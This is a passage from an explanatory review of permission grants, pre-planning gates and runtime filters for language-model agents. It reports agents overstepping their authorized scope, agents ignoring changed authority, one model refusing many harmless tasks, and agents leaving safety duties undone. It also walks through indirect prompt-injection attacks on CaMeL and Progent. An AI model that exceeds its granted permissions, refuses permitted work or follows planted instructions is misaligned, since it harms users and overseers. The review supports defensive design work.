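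*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TEMPESTPY, a software library that adds shields to standard training programs. As in the work of Alshiekh and colleagues, "pre-shields" act before the agent chooses and "post-shields" act after. A pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that can accept a list of permitted actions. A post-shield works with any algorithm, including one whose inner workings the user cannot change, but its corrections may bias what the agent learns. Many users may therefore choose between them based on compatibility rather than on which would give better behaviour.

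TEMPESTPY also replaces the strict line between safe and unsafe with a risk threshold. The risk of an action is the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits the action if this risk is at most a chosen threshold, such as 1%. If no action qualifies, the pre-shield offers those with the lowest risk, so the agent always has a move.

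If each action may carry up to a 1% risk, the risk over a whole run can be much higher, because the agent may take a small risk again at each step. An agent that took 100 independent 1% risks would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of at least one violation. This is true whether the shield checks actions before or after the agent chooses, since both kinds of shield use the same risk values.

### Why the equivalence fails for language-model agents

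The two positions give the same guarantee because the shield can evaluate every action before the agent chooses. That is easy for a robot with four moves, but a coding agent writes its commands as text. If a command consists of 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) and each can be any of 100,000, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible commands. No shield can check them all in advance and list the safe ones.

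A gate can still mask actions more coarsely by withholding a whole tool, but in the "clean up old branches" case, removing the delete function would also have blocked the harmless deletion of local branches. A filter only has to check the command the agent wrote. Gates and filters are still equivalent for agents with a short, fixed list of actions, such as one that can only set a thermostat to one of ten temperatures.

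Of the two post-posed methods, replacement is easier to apply to text commands, because the fallback can be to refuse the command and ask the user. Projection would need a measure of distance between commands. For example, deleting only the local branches looks like the nearest safe version of deleting the remote ones, but that is a judgement about what the user wanted, which no standard formula supplies. Rejecting a command and letting the agent try again also no longer reproduces masking, because a language model that receives the refusal as part of its next input isn't sampling from the same probabilities again.

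Language-model agents also lack the environment model that the guarantee depends on. An engineer can put an upper limit on the water flowing into a tank, but nobody has a comparable model of what may follow when an agent emails a customer or changes a company's code. Krasowski and colleagues say that provably safe methods do not apply where no such model exists. Even for a system as simple as a bouncing ball described by height and speed, Brorholt and colleagues needed 41 hours to compute a shield that was safe by construction. An approximation based on sampled simulations took 19 minutes and produced no unsafe run in a million test episodes, but it had no proof of safety. TEMPESTPY is also limited to small state spaces, and users have to write the model themselves for anything outside its own grid worlds.

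An agent could instead learn its shield from experience. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes an agent that stores each catastrophic combination of state and action in a table and is barred from repeating it. Several agents can share one table, so that one agent's mistake protects the others. Each catastrophe still has to happen once before the table can block it, and something has to identify which action caused it. The table also fails in continuous environments, where exactly the same state almost never recurs. A coding agent's state, which includes all the files and the conversation so far, would rarely recur either. Without a model, a checker in either position has to rely on rules or judgement about the proposed action and loses the mathematical guarantee.

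The equivalence also requires both checks to evaluate the same thing. Both kinds of shield evaluate an action in a particular state, but a gate that only accepts or refuses a task allows or blocks all possible plans for it together. If one plan in a thousand is harmful, a filter can reject that plan and allow the others. The gate must either block the other 999 too or leave the agent able to choose the harmful one. With the same safety rule, such a gate therefore either refuses more harmless work than an accurate filter or lets more harm through.

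## How can an AI agent's permissions be settled before it plans?

A gate for a software agent can accept a task but limit what the agent can use, instead of accepting or refusing the task outright. These limits make many harmful plans impossible to carry out while leaving most harmless ones possible.

### Granting tools, data, money and time

A **permission grant** is a standing statement of the tools, data, amounts and time an agent may use. For the task "clean up old branches", a grant might give the agent write access to one repository on the programmer's machine for the next hour, but no account on the shared server. A purchasing agent might get a card loaded with $100.

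Under the security principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its job requires. Surapani and colleagues argue that designers have to apply this principle to agents at several levels, including which tools the agent can see, which recipients, files or amounts it may name, and how much of a tool's output reaches the model. A gate can easily restrict which tools are visible, but it can fix recipients and amounts only if somebody knows them beforehand.

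Existing permission systems are often too coarse for this. OAuth, the usual way for an online service to let a program act on a user's account, grants permission for a type of operation. In an example from *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, a user who wants an agent to transfer $100 to Bob has to authorize transfers in general. The paper proposes that submitting a task should authorize only the specific operations it implies. Surapani and colleagues reply that how a task divides into such operations can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may contain requests beyond what the user intended.

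A sandbox enforces a grant of permissions by blocking everything the grant doesn't cover. *Permission Denied* (2026) tests coding agents in sandboxes that restrict network connections, files and system privileges. At the strictest level, the agent can reach only a fixed list of network addresses, can write only to a few directories, and has no elevated privileges. The operating system applies the limits to every process the agent starts, so the agent can't get around them by launching another program.

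A sandbox that contains no credentials for the shared server works as a gate, while a list of permitted network addresses is a filter that applies an earlier decision. With either in place, the agent in the branch case could still delete the wrong local branch, and if the user meant the remote branches, it could not finish the job. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

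### Deriving permissions from the request

Writing permissions by hand for every task is impractical, so researchers have tried to derive them from the user's request. They want to do this before the agent reads anything else, because emails, web pages and files can contain instructions planted by an attacker, a technique called indirect prompt injection. An agent that has read them may already be following the attacker's instructions.

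CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. A privileged model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
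2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the email as a variable. The privileged model never reads its contents.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns Bob's address.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a security policy. It has tracked where every value came from, so it can tell that the address came from an untrusted email and ask the user to confirm an unknown recipient.

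The first three steps depend on a gate, which is fixed in advance. In CaMeL, the planner may use only trusted text, and the quarantined model, which reads untrusted text, gets no tools. The fourth step is a filter. Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023 without that filter, and the CaMeL paper showed why it was needed. A planted instruction cannot add a step to the program, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's.

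*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a changing list of rules instead of a fixed program. Each rule allows or forbids a tool when its parameters meet certain conditions, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A model writes the first rules from this request, and they allow only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks the agent to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary on the chat service Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting.

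Progent then compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. With A(P) standing for the set of calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. A logic solver makes this comparison, so no model can be talked into a different answer. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, as the Slack tools do here. When the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient, which needs no approval. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

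The first policy is a gate, and checking each call against the rules is a filter. Approving an expansion is also a gate for later calls, but it is more exposed to attack than the first policy because the material that prompted the expansion may come from an attacker.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted instructions. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The first policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from what a model could infer from the request. In the main test, all updates that expanded the agent's permissions were approved automatically. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the updates were expansions that needed approval.

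The same experiment included a defence that acted only before planning, when a model listed the tools the task required and removed the rest. It let through more attacks than Progent and completed fewer tasks, because it could only keep or remove a whole tool. Progent could keep the Slack tool and restrict who received its messages. That restriction requires checking each call, so the result favours setting permissions before planning and enforcing them when the agent calls a tool over only removing tools beforehand.

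Some later models gain little from these defences because they already resist most attacks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. They switched off the policies on tool calls, so their results measure only the effect of isolating the planner. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Most of that 12.9% came from GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). Without any defence, the rate was only 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5.

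However, the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to their target, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that in large-scale tests, adaptive attackers have succeeded against every frontier model evaluated. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, which may have helped keep its rate low. For current models, the case for CaMeL therefore depends more on its guarantee against untried attacks than on the attacks it stopped in this test.

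Agents with that guarantee complete fewer tasks. On another benchmark, of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One difficulty is that the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before any output exists. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool to get reasonable results.

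Neither system would help the user with the old branches much. CaMeL's privileged model would write a program that lists the branches, selects the old ones and deletes them. An instruction hidden in a branch name could not add a step to that program, but the model would have to choose between local and remote branches from only four words, and a wrong choice would become part of the trusted program. Progent's first policy could contain the same mistake, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request may lead to a policy that allows too much.

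### When one agent instructs another

Permissions settled for one agent can fail when it delegates, because the второй agent treats the instructions it receives as the user's own. If the main agent tells a helper to delete twelve named branches on the shared server, the helper's delete command matches that order exactly. Claude Code checks the delegation when it happens and can refuse it. A second check runs when the helper returns its results, but it only attaches a warning, since the helper has already acted.

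Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that CaMeL has the same weakness. They protected a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent separately with CaMeL, then asked the system to message Julie on Slack with a summary of job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator's planner never read it, but the coordinator's program pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the entire message as its user's request, and its planner added a step that emailed the data out. Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that if agents can pass on what their tools return, any system with two or more agents and one untrusted tool has some request for which untrusted text shapes an agent's plan.

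The remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each handover into an instruction that must not depend on any tool's output and values that the receiving planner cannot read. It stopped the few attacks that had still succeeded, but lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

Multi-CaMeL would not protect the remote branches, though. The main agent could pass the twelve names as values and tell the helper to delete them, without any untrusted text reaching a planner. Claude Code's check is more likely to work because it compares the handover with what the user wanted, but it relies on a model's judgement. Giving the helper fewer permissions would work without that judgement, since a helper that only has to list branches doesn't need the right to delete them. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) finds that the authorization in current coding agents is too coarse for this, because a single policy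 for the whole task cannot give two agents different authority.

### The request does not determine the plan

All of these mechanisms face the objection that a user's request doesn't determine the agent's plan. If a gate allows every reasonable plan, it grants more permissions than the agent will need, but narrowing it will block some good plans. In Progent's example, no one could have told from the user's request that the agent would need Slack.

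Even complete knowledge of a task sometimes doesn't determine which permissions to grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for their services. On Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's online services, 29.8–33.3% of tasks had more than one smallest sufficient grant, and the alternatives authorized different operations. For Google, the figure was 3.2%. The difference suggests that how often this happens depends largely on how a service divides up its permissions.

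Granting an agent more permissions than it needs matters because the agent can end up using them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which a less privileged tool would have been enough. Six of the eleven agents tested chose a more privileged one in over 30% of cases.

Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, tested whether models can write good grants. They gave models 120 realistic terminal tasks, let them inspect the environment as well as the instruction, and asked for a policy stating which files the agent could read, write or execute. Human reviewers had checked the correct permissions, and automated tests measured whether the task and various attacks succeeded under each policy. Frontier models often left out access that the task required while also granting access that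 was unnecessary or sensitive. Making them more cautious or more generous would therefore correct only one of the two errors. More reasoning didn't help either, because each model just made its own kind of error more consistently.

Yan and colleagues got better results by having the model first simulate the task to find all the access it might need, then review each item and remove what it could not justify. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had granted too little access, and reduced successful attacks for every model. The improvement partly supports the objection, since the models wrote better permissions after working out a rough plan.

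Ji and colleagues gave agents 2,208 prompts, varying how clearly the instructions described the target and the action, and how much harm a mistake could do. The agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted, or 27.0–46.3% of all runs. Vague descriptions of the target caused more errors than vague descriptions of the action, and agents that acted on the vaguest target descriptions usually hit a wrong object. The potential for harm had almost no effect on how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% when it would have affected shared systems.

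*Overeager Coding Agents* tested Claude Code on 76 pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether they included a paragraph describing what the user had agreed to. Removing the paragraph raised the share of runs with an unauthorized action from 0.0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a larger set that also varied the wording, files and distractions, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. Written limits seem to help, but it is unclear how much, and the agent can still ignore them.

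The objection is convincing against grants that try to match the plan exactly, but weaker against grants that exclude a whole area of risk. Ji and colleagues found that agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14.4–37.6% of runs on seven kinds of task that change a single object, such as an issue or a build file. On two kinds that work through shared infrastructure, such as traffic routing and alerts, the figures were 59.8% and 77.2%. Because this difference depends on which systems the agent can reach, a gate can take it into account without knowing the plan.

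### Granting less at first

Designers can also accept that the first grant will be imperfect and change it during the task. *Lingering Authority* (2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor that grants coding agents access one stage at a time. In its example, an agent must carry a timeout setting from one file to another. It starts with access to the first file and a test command, gains access to the second file when it reaches that stage, and loses it when the stage closes. The agent can request only access that the task's contract already lists, so someone still has to anticipate what it might need. Earlier approvals can also go out of date. Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* that an agent's authority needs checking again when an action takes lasting effect, which adds a filter on top of the original grant.

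The agent can also ask the user for what the request leaves out. "Which branches?" is a better question than "Allow this command?" because the user cannot answer it by clicking "approve" out of habit. Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but not when more harm was possible. The surrounding software also affected how often they asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex and in 10.5% in the open-source program OpenCode.

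The coding agent OpenHands asks before continuing. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, it overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4–27.7% for three more permissive products. It also completed slightly more tasks. The products differ in other ways, and the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out, so asking may not explain the whole gap.

A grant can also start with actions that are easy to undo. Claude Code lets its agent edit files inside the project without having a model check the edits, partly because the user can review them through version control. The limit to reversible actions has to come from outside the model, because the agents in Ji and colleagues' tests acted about as readily whether or not a mistake could be undone. It doesn't protect against leaks, because nobody can recall data once it has been sent.

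The branch case combines all three replies. The agent first gets read-only permission and lists the branches with their dates. The user picks which to remove, and the agent gets permission to delete those branches, which expires after a few minutes. The list already contains most of the plan by then, so the user is reviewing a plan as much as authorizing actions in advance.

Current products settle few permissions beforehand. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they mostly ask for permission as each action comes up or leave the decision to a model. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode had no way to approve actions in advance, and its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. Research prototypes settle more beforehand, but only six of the 21 that Michael and Roesner surveyed clearly let users change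 or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed this only between sessions. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, gave users no way to withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it, and an old session still had that access when reopened.

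## How is a finished plan or proposed action vetoed?

Current agents settle few permissions before planning, so they depend heavily on a filter that runs just before each tool call. The filter can apply fixed rules, as the Open Agent Passport does, or use a second model to judge the call, as Claude Code does in auto mode.

### A filter made of rules

Uchibeke designed the Open Agent Passport for agents that spend money, read files and send messages. Each agent has a passport, a digitally signed record of what it may do. The paper's sample passport lets an agent fetch web pages, read files and charge payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day. Each kind of action has a policy pack, a short list of conditions for refusing it, such as an amount above the passport's limit.

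The program that runs the agent pauses before every tool call and hands the call to the checker. This happens outside the model, so an agent that someone has talked into making a transfer still needs the checker's approval. The checker computes

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

where T is the tool call, P the passport and Π the policy packs. D is the decision (allow, deny or escalate to a person) and L is a signed log entry. The checks run in a fixed order:

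1. Is the passport active?
2. Does it list this kind of action?
3. Does a policy pack exist for this kind of action?
4. Has the agent's identity been verified as thoroughly as the pack requires?
5. Does the call avoid every condition for refusal in the pack?
6. Does the passport require a person's approval? If so, escalate. If not, allow.

The checker denies a call if the answer to any of the first five questions is "no" or if the call lacks a required field. It also denies every call if the authorization service is down, unless the operator has chosen to let calls through during development. The specification includes escalation, but the reference software does not implement it yet.

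The rules may contain only comparisons and tests of whether an item is on a list, so the same inputs always produce the same decision. The median decision took 53 milliseconds on the company's servers, excluding network time. Checking on a local machine took 174 milliseconds because it required launching a separate Python process.

Uchibeke's company, APort Technologies, tested its own product in a public contest in which participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorized transfers. At the easiest level, the policy allowed large transfers to any recipient, and 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. The model declined to request a transfer in 202 attempts, while the filter stopped only five. At the hardest level, which had a restrictive policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded and the $5,000 prize went unclaimed.

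The two policies differed in what they allowed, which limits the comparison. Uchibeke describes the strict policy as permitting no actions and setting a $0 limit, under which even a legitimate transfer would fail. The result is good evidence that persuading the model did not get anyone past the filter, but it doesn't show that the filter can separate fraudulent transfers from legitimate ones, because the strict policy would block both.

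In the branch case, such rules could not determine whether the user wanted remote branches deleted, because they compare fields rather than interpret requests.

### A filter made of a model

Anthropic built auto mode after finding that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. Auto mode replaces most prompts by sorting actions into three tiers. The first tier covers actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, and actions that the user's rules allow. The second covers edits to files inside the project. Actions in these two tiers run without a model's review. All other actions, including shell commands, web requests and delegation to other agents, go to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block them.

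Many users had told Claude Code to allow any Python command, which in practice allows almost anything. Auto mode suspends such broad rules, because otherwise the riskiest commands would never reach the classifier.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons through it before making a final decision. More than twenty default rules define what to block, such as destroying data, weakening security, running untrusted code or bypassing review. The classifier then considers a few exceptions and whether the user authorized the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction.

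The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's own prose, nor does it receive the tool results, which may contain planted instructions. When Anthropic tested the classifier with the agent's messages and tool results included, it did worse on a set of real actions that had gone too far. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier also receives the project's standing instructions, but not read-only lookups.

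Judging consent is the hardest part. The full system let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions, and in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly. For example, "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) does not authorize a force-push, which can overwrite colleagues' work. Under the current documentation, an approval must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite, and it covers only one action unless the user says otherwise.

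After a denial, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. In one of Anthropic's own cases, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. Because the agent can continue after a denial, a false block usually leads to just one retry, but a persistent agent also gets more chances to find something the classifier will allow. Auto mode therefore pauses after three denials in a row or twenty in a session, and the user has to approve actions again.

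Anthropic's original design ended the program if nobody was present to answer. According to the current documentation, the blocked action does not run, but Claude keeps working. Unattended runs have therefore lost a limit that Anthropic had called the backstop against an agent that keeps pushing for an outcome the user would not want.

### Commands that hide their effects

Both filters judge an action mainly by its description. That works for a payment, which states its amount and recipient, but a shell command may reveal little about its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes "make clean && make" to remove old build files and recompile a program. The command runs whatever instructions the project's Makefile contains. In one project these delete only the build folder, while in another they delete the source code and its history.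 A filter that reads only the command cannot distinguish the two cases, just as a gate cannot distinguish the plans that could follow from one request.

The Caper system runs the command before judging it, in a sandbox with no network connection, and withholds the output from the agent. It records which files changed, which credentials the command read and which connections it attempted. A model compares this record with the user's task. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If not, Caper restores the sandbox to its earlier state and sends the agent the reason. Caper still works as a filter because nothing leaves the sandbox before the verdict.

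Wu, Chen and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. Caper, which gives the model a report of the command's observed effects, allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the harmless ones. Without the report, the same model allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. When asked to predict the effects instead, it allowed harm in 3.9% but still blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks.

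On a broader benchmark of 682 tasks called SABER, harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks without an approval system, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Auto mode ran with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so its result doesn't apply to the product as Anthropic ships it. The benchmark with the twins also targets exactly the weakness that Caper addresses, but the comparison within it is convincing because the twins in each pair have identical text and differ only in their effects. The sandbox adds about half a second to each allowed command, on top of a median of 3.2 seconds for the model's decision.

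### Harm from permitted steps

Even when every action is transparent, harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. The sample passport allows $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per day. Six payments of $5,000 each respect the first limit but come to $30,000. In symbols, having xᵢ ≤ 5,000 for every payment i does not guarantee that

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ 25,000

The published rules can use only the call and its policy, so they keep no running total. Uchibeke acknowledges this gap, and a draft of the next version adds totals over a moving time window.

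To catch an agent that reads a confidential file and later emails its contents, the checker must track where the text came from, which a running total does not do. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that runs outside the agent and records which messages, tool calls and results led to which others. Its rules can block data that came from a sensitive source from reaching an outside recipient, even if the data passed through several agents and tools on the way. They can also require a particular approval in the history that led to a call.

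Such rules protect only against combinations that their writers thought of. The writers also have to decide which later actions a file could have influenced. Once a model has read a confidential file, anything it writes afterwards might reflect the contents, but a rule that blocks all later emails would stop many harmless ones. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which also checks combinations, found that accurate enforcement requires reasoning about the task as well as the tools, though it tested only 16 tools in 20 scenarios.

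*Cordon* (2026) instead treats the whole task as a transaction. The system holds irreversible effects until it can check the task's results together, so it checks the confidential file and the outgoing email at the same time. This suits a batch of payments at the end of the day better than a conversation, because an agent that needs a customer's answer cannot hold back its question until the task is over.

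Auto mode's classifier can detect combinations of actions because it receives the earlier tool calls, and it treats chained commands as one action. In an optional mode where Claude writes a program that makes many tool calls, the classifier reviews the program once before it runs, rather than reviewing each call. It can assess how the steps fit together, but not the values that appear while the program runs.

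### Approvals that no longer fit

Because some time passes between a checker's approval and the action, the approval may no longer apply when the software acts. The software may carry out something other than what the checker approved, or the facts behind the approval may have changed.

Santos-Grueiro documents two kinds of approval failure in 17 security advisories for three agent products in use. All the flaws have since been fixed. In 12 cases, the approval did not cover the executed effect, even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts had changed. *From Approval to Execution* (2026) shows how the executed action can differ from the approved one. A user approves writing to one file, and the software saves the proposal. When it later rebuilds the action from stored data that has since changed, it writes to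 a different file.

Agents rarely catch such problems themselves. Santos-Grueiro tested five models, and when they received no signal that their authority had changed, all five usually completed their tasks with unauthorized effects, even when they could have discovered the change by checking.

Wu and colleagues, in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, propose binding each approval to a single exact action. The action x must be complete before the checker judges it, down to the recipient and amount. The checker computes a digital fingerprint, id(x), from a standardized form of the action, so that changing any relevant detail changes the fingerprint. Approval can then lead to an **execution grant**, a permission to carry out that one action once. Just before the action runs, the system checks the grant again. An action x′ may use it only if

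- id(x′) = id(x),
- the grant is unused, unexpired and not withdrawn, and
- the policies, evidence and context are the same as at approval.

In the branch case, a grant to delete twelve named branches would not cover a thirteenth. If the recorded context included the latest change on each branch, the grant would also fail if a colleague added work to one of them. The second check, the use of the grant, and the deletion must happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise, the colleague could add work between the check and the deletion.

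The company behind the proposal built a small reference version for bank transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant produced exactly one transfer. This shows that the single-use rule can work in software, but not that it would work in production. The design also cannot check whether the recorded intent matches what the user wanted, and it offers no protection if the agent can reach the bank by another route.

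Fatmi's Faramesh similarly ties each approval to the exact action, the policy version and the state of the system. In the company's own benchmark, all 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated policy failed, and the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds. Auto mode has a narrower safeguard, which can deny an action if a user's script alters it after the review.

Blocking an action whenever anything has changed since the agent last read the data causes false blocks. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and may go into use. A routine audit note then changes the snapshot's version number, as a failed validation would. A filter that compares version numbers blocks the agent in both cases, but a filter that checks whether the snapshot is still eligible blocks it only after a failed validation.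 To build the more precise check, someone must identify the facts that matter, which is easy for eligibility but harder for whether the user still wants the action.

Rechecking with a slow model may not help if the situation changes quickly. *Approved Too Late* (2026) examines software that continually adjusts itself, so a language model's approval can expire as the system changes. As with robots, the system then needs a fast final check after the slow model's judgement.

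A user's prohibition can also get lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Auto mode's classifier finds instructions such as "don't push" by rereading the conversation before each decision, so it misses the instruction if Claude Code has dropped that message. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

### Duties left undone

A filter that only forbids actions cannot stop an agent from leaving out something necessary. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, describe an agent that added a "remember me" option to a website's login. It changed the code, passed the tests and stopped, and none of these actions was forbidden. But it never added a check on the server to reject expired sessions, so an old login cookie would keep working longer than it should.

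Feng and colleagues measured how common this is in coding runs that had produced working software. With the model GLM-5.3, 56.92% of the runs left a safety duty unfulfilled and 30.00% contained a forbidden action, with some runs doing both. A language model assigned these labels, and one could call many of the omissions ordinary security bugs, but they would still get past a filter that checks only for forbidden actions.

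Feng and colleagues then built a benchmark of 240 runs, half of which contained unfulfilled duties. Two software engineers checked the labels. The best existing model found 48.97% of the duties, while models built specifically as safety guards found at most 5.60%. Duties were harder to find when the agent had done a lot since they arose, and when a run contained several. In runs with five duties, the tested models found fewer than a quarter of them on average.

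The remedy is to check the agent's decision to stop as if it were an action. Feng and colleagues trained a small model, ObligationGuard, to list what remains to be done when a coding agent tries to finish. It found 57.52% of the duties in the benchmark. On 186 other tasks, its advice raised the share that the agent completed both correctly and securely from 6.5% to 15.1%, while telling the agent to recheck its work raised it to 8.1%. The share of working solutions hardly changed. The agent received the advice only once and could ignore it. A true filter would block the agent from finishing until it had dealt with the list, which might improve the results or might keep the agent doing pointless work.

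A gate can make some duties unnecessary. For example, an agent that receives a credential that expires after an hour does not have to remember to delete it.

### Changes left half-finished

A veto can also do damage if it comes in the middle of a job. Suppose a filter lets an agent change a database password but then blocks it from saving the new password where an application looks for it. (Auto mode blocks writes to password stores by default.) The application can no longer log in, and the system is worse off than if the agent had finished or never started. The veto needs a fallback, as it does when a robot arm stops while holding a load.

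One fallback is to restore an earlier copy. Caper does this automatically for files in its sandbox. Leaving this to the agent works less well. YoloFS, another system in the same experiments, shows the agent what each command changed and lets it decide whether to undo it. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and 35.3% of the 102 ended in harm. Neither system can take back anything that has already left the sandbox, so Caper disconnects the network first.

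For changes elsewhere, the system can carry out compensating actions, such as refunding a payment. If the agent has completed operations o₁, o₂, …, oₖ, the system reverses them from last to first:

oₖ⁻¹, …, o₂⁻¹, o₁⁻¹

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires any policy that authorizes an action with outside effects to also specify how to compensate for it. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, and others are difficult to undo once other agents have built on the change. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns against relying on a language model to find the right compensating action, because it may invent one. Compensation can also fail, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, and it depends on how the outside service behaves. Restoring the agent itself to an earlier state is also risky,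 because it may have no record of a payment it made after that point and make the payment again.

Few systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

Avoiding the half-finished state is often easier. A filter that reads the whole plan can approve or refuse the two password steps together before either begins, and the agent can leave irreversible steps until last. But reviewing the plan this early gives the filter less detail, because some later commands may depend on results that do not exist yet.

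### Must a decision earn the right to act?

Lavi argues that authorization, safety filters and risk scores all leave out a more basic question, whether a decision should be allowed to become executable at all. Under the proposed "Right-to-Act" rule, an AI system's decision must earn the right to proceed before ordinary validation begins. If C₁, …, Cₙ are the required conditions, each equal to 1 when it holds and 0 when it fails, then a decision a may proceed only if

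Cᵢ(a) = 1 for every i

Otherwise the system waits, asks for more information or refers the decision to a person.

Lavi contrasts this with a weighted score, in which strong signals can outweigh a missing condition. Suppose a platform suspends an account when the average of four signals reaches 0.7. Three signals indicate abuse and score 1. The fourth records whether anyone has verified the context, and it scores 0 because no one has. The average is 0.75, so the platform suspends the account, even though a hacked device might explain the suspicious activity. The Right-to-Act rule would hold back the decision until someone verified the context.

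The point about scores is correct, but it doesn't establish a new kind of check. The Open Agent Passport already denies a call if any single condition fails, and execution grants work the same way. A score can do this too if its threshold is the maximum, since every signal must then be perfect. Lavi distinguishes the proposal from Uchibeke's by saying that Right-to-Act checks whether an action is legitimate, rather than whether a policy permits it. But the paper doesn't define the conditions for legitimacy, and its examples, such as sufficient evidence, reversibility and timing, could all be rules in an ordinary policy.

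Running this check before the others changes little either. If every check can veto an action and the checks use the same information, their order doesn't affect which actions are allowed. It affects only the time spent and the reason recorded for a refusal.

The advice to treat missing context as a reason to stop, and to plan for waiting as a normal outcome, is still useful. Following it also holds back some harmless decisions, an effect the paper does not measure. If ten independent conditions each wrongly fail for 2% of harmless decisions, together they hold back 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% of them.

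## Where do proposals to limit AI capabilities place the decision?

Permission grants and filters restrict what a planner can do without changing its goals. Proposals for controlling much more capable systems apply this approach, called **capability control**, to whole models. *Capability control method*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, defines it as preventing bad outcomes by restricting what an AI can do. The alternative is motivation selection, which tries to shape the AI's goals.

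The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this division in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human abilities. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists four main kinds of capability control:

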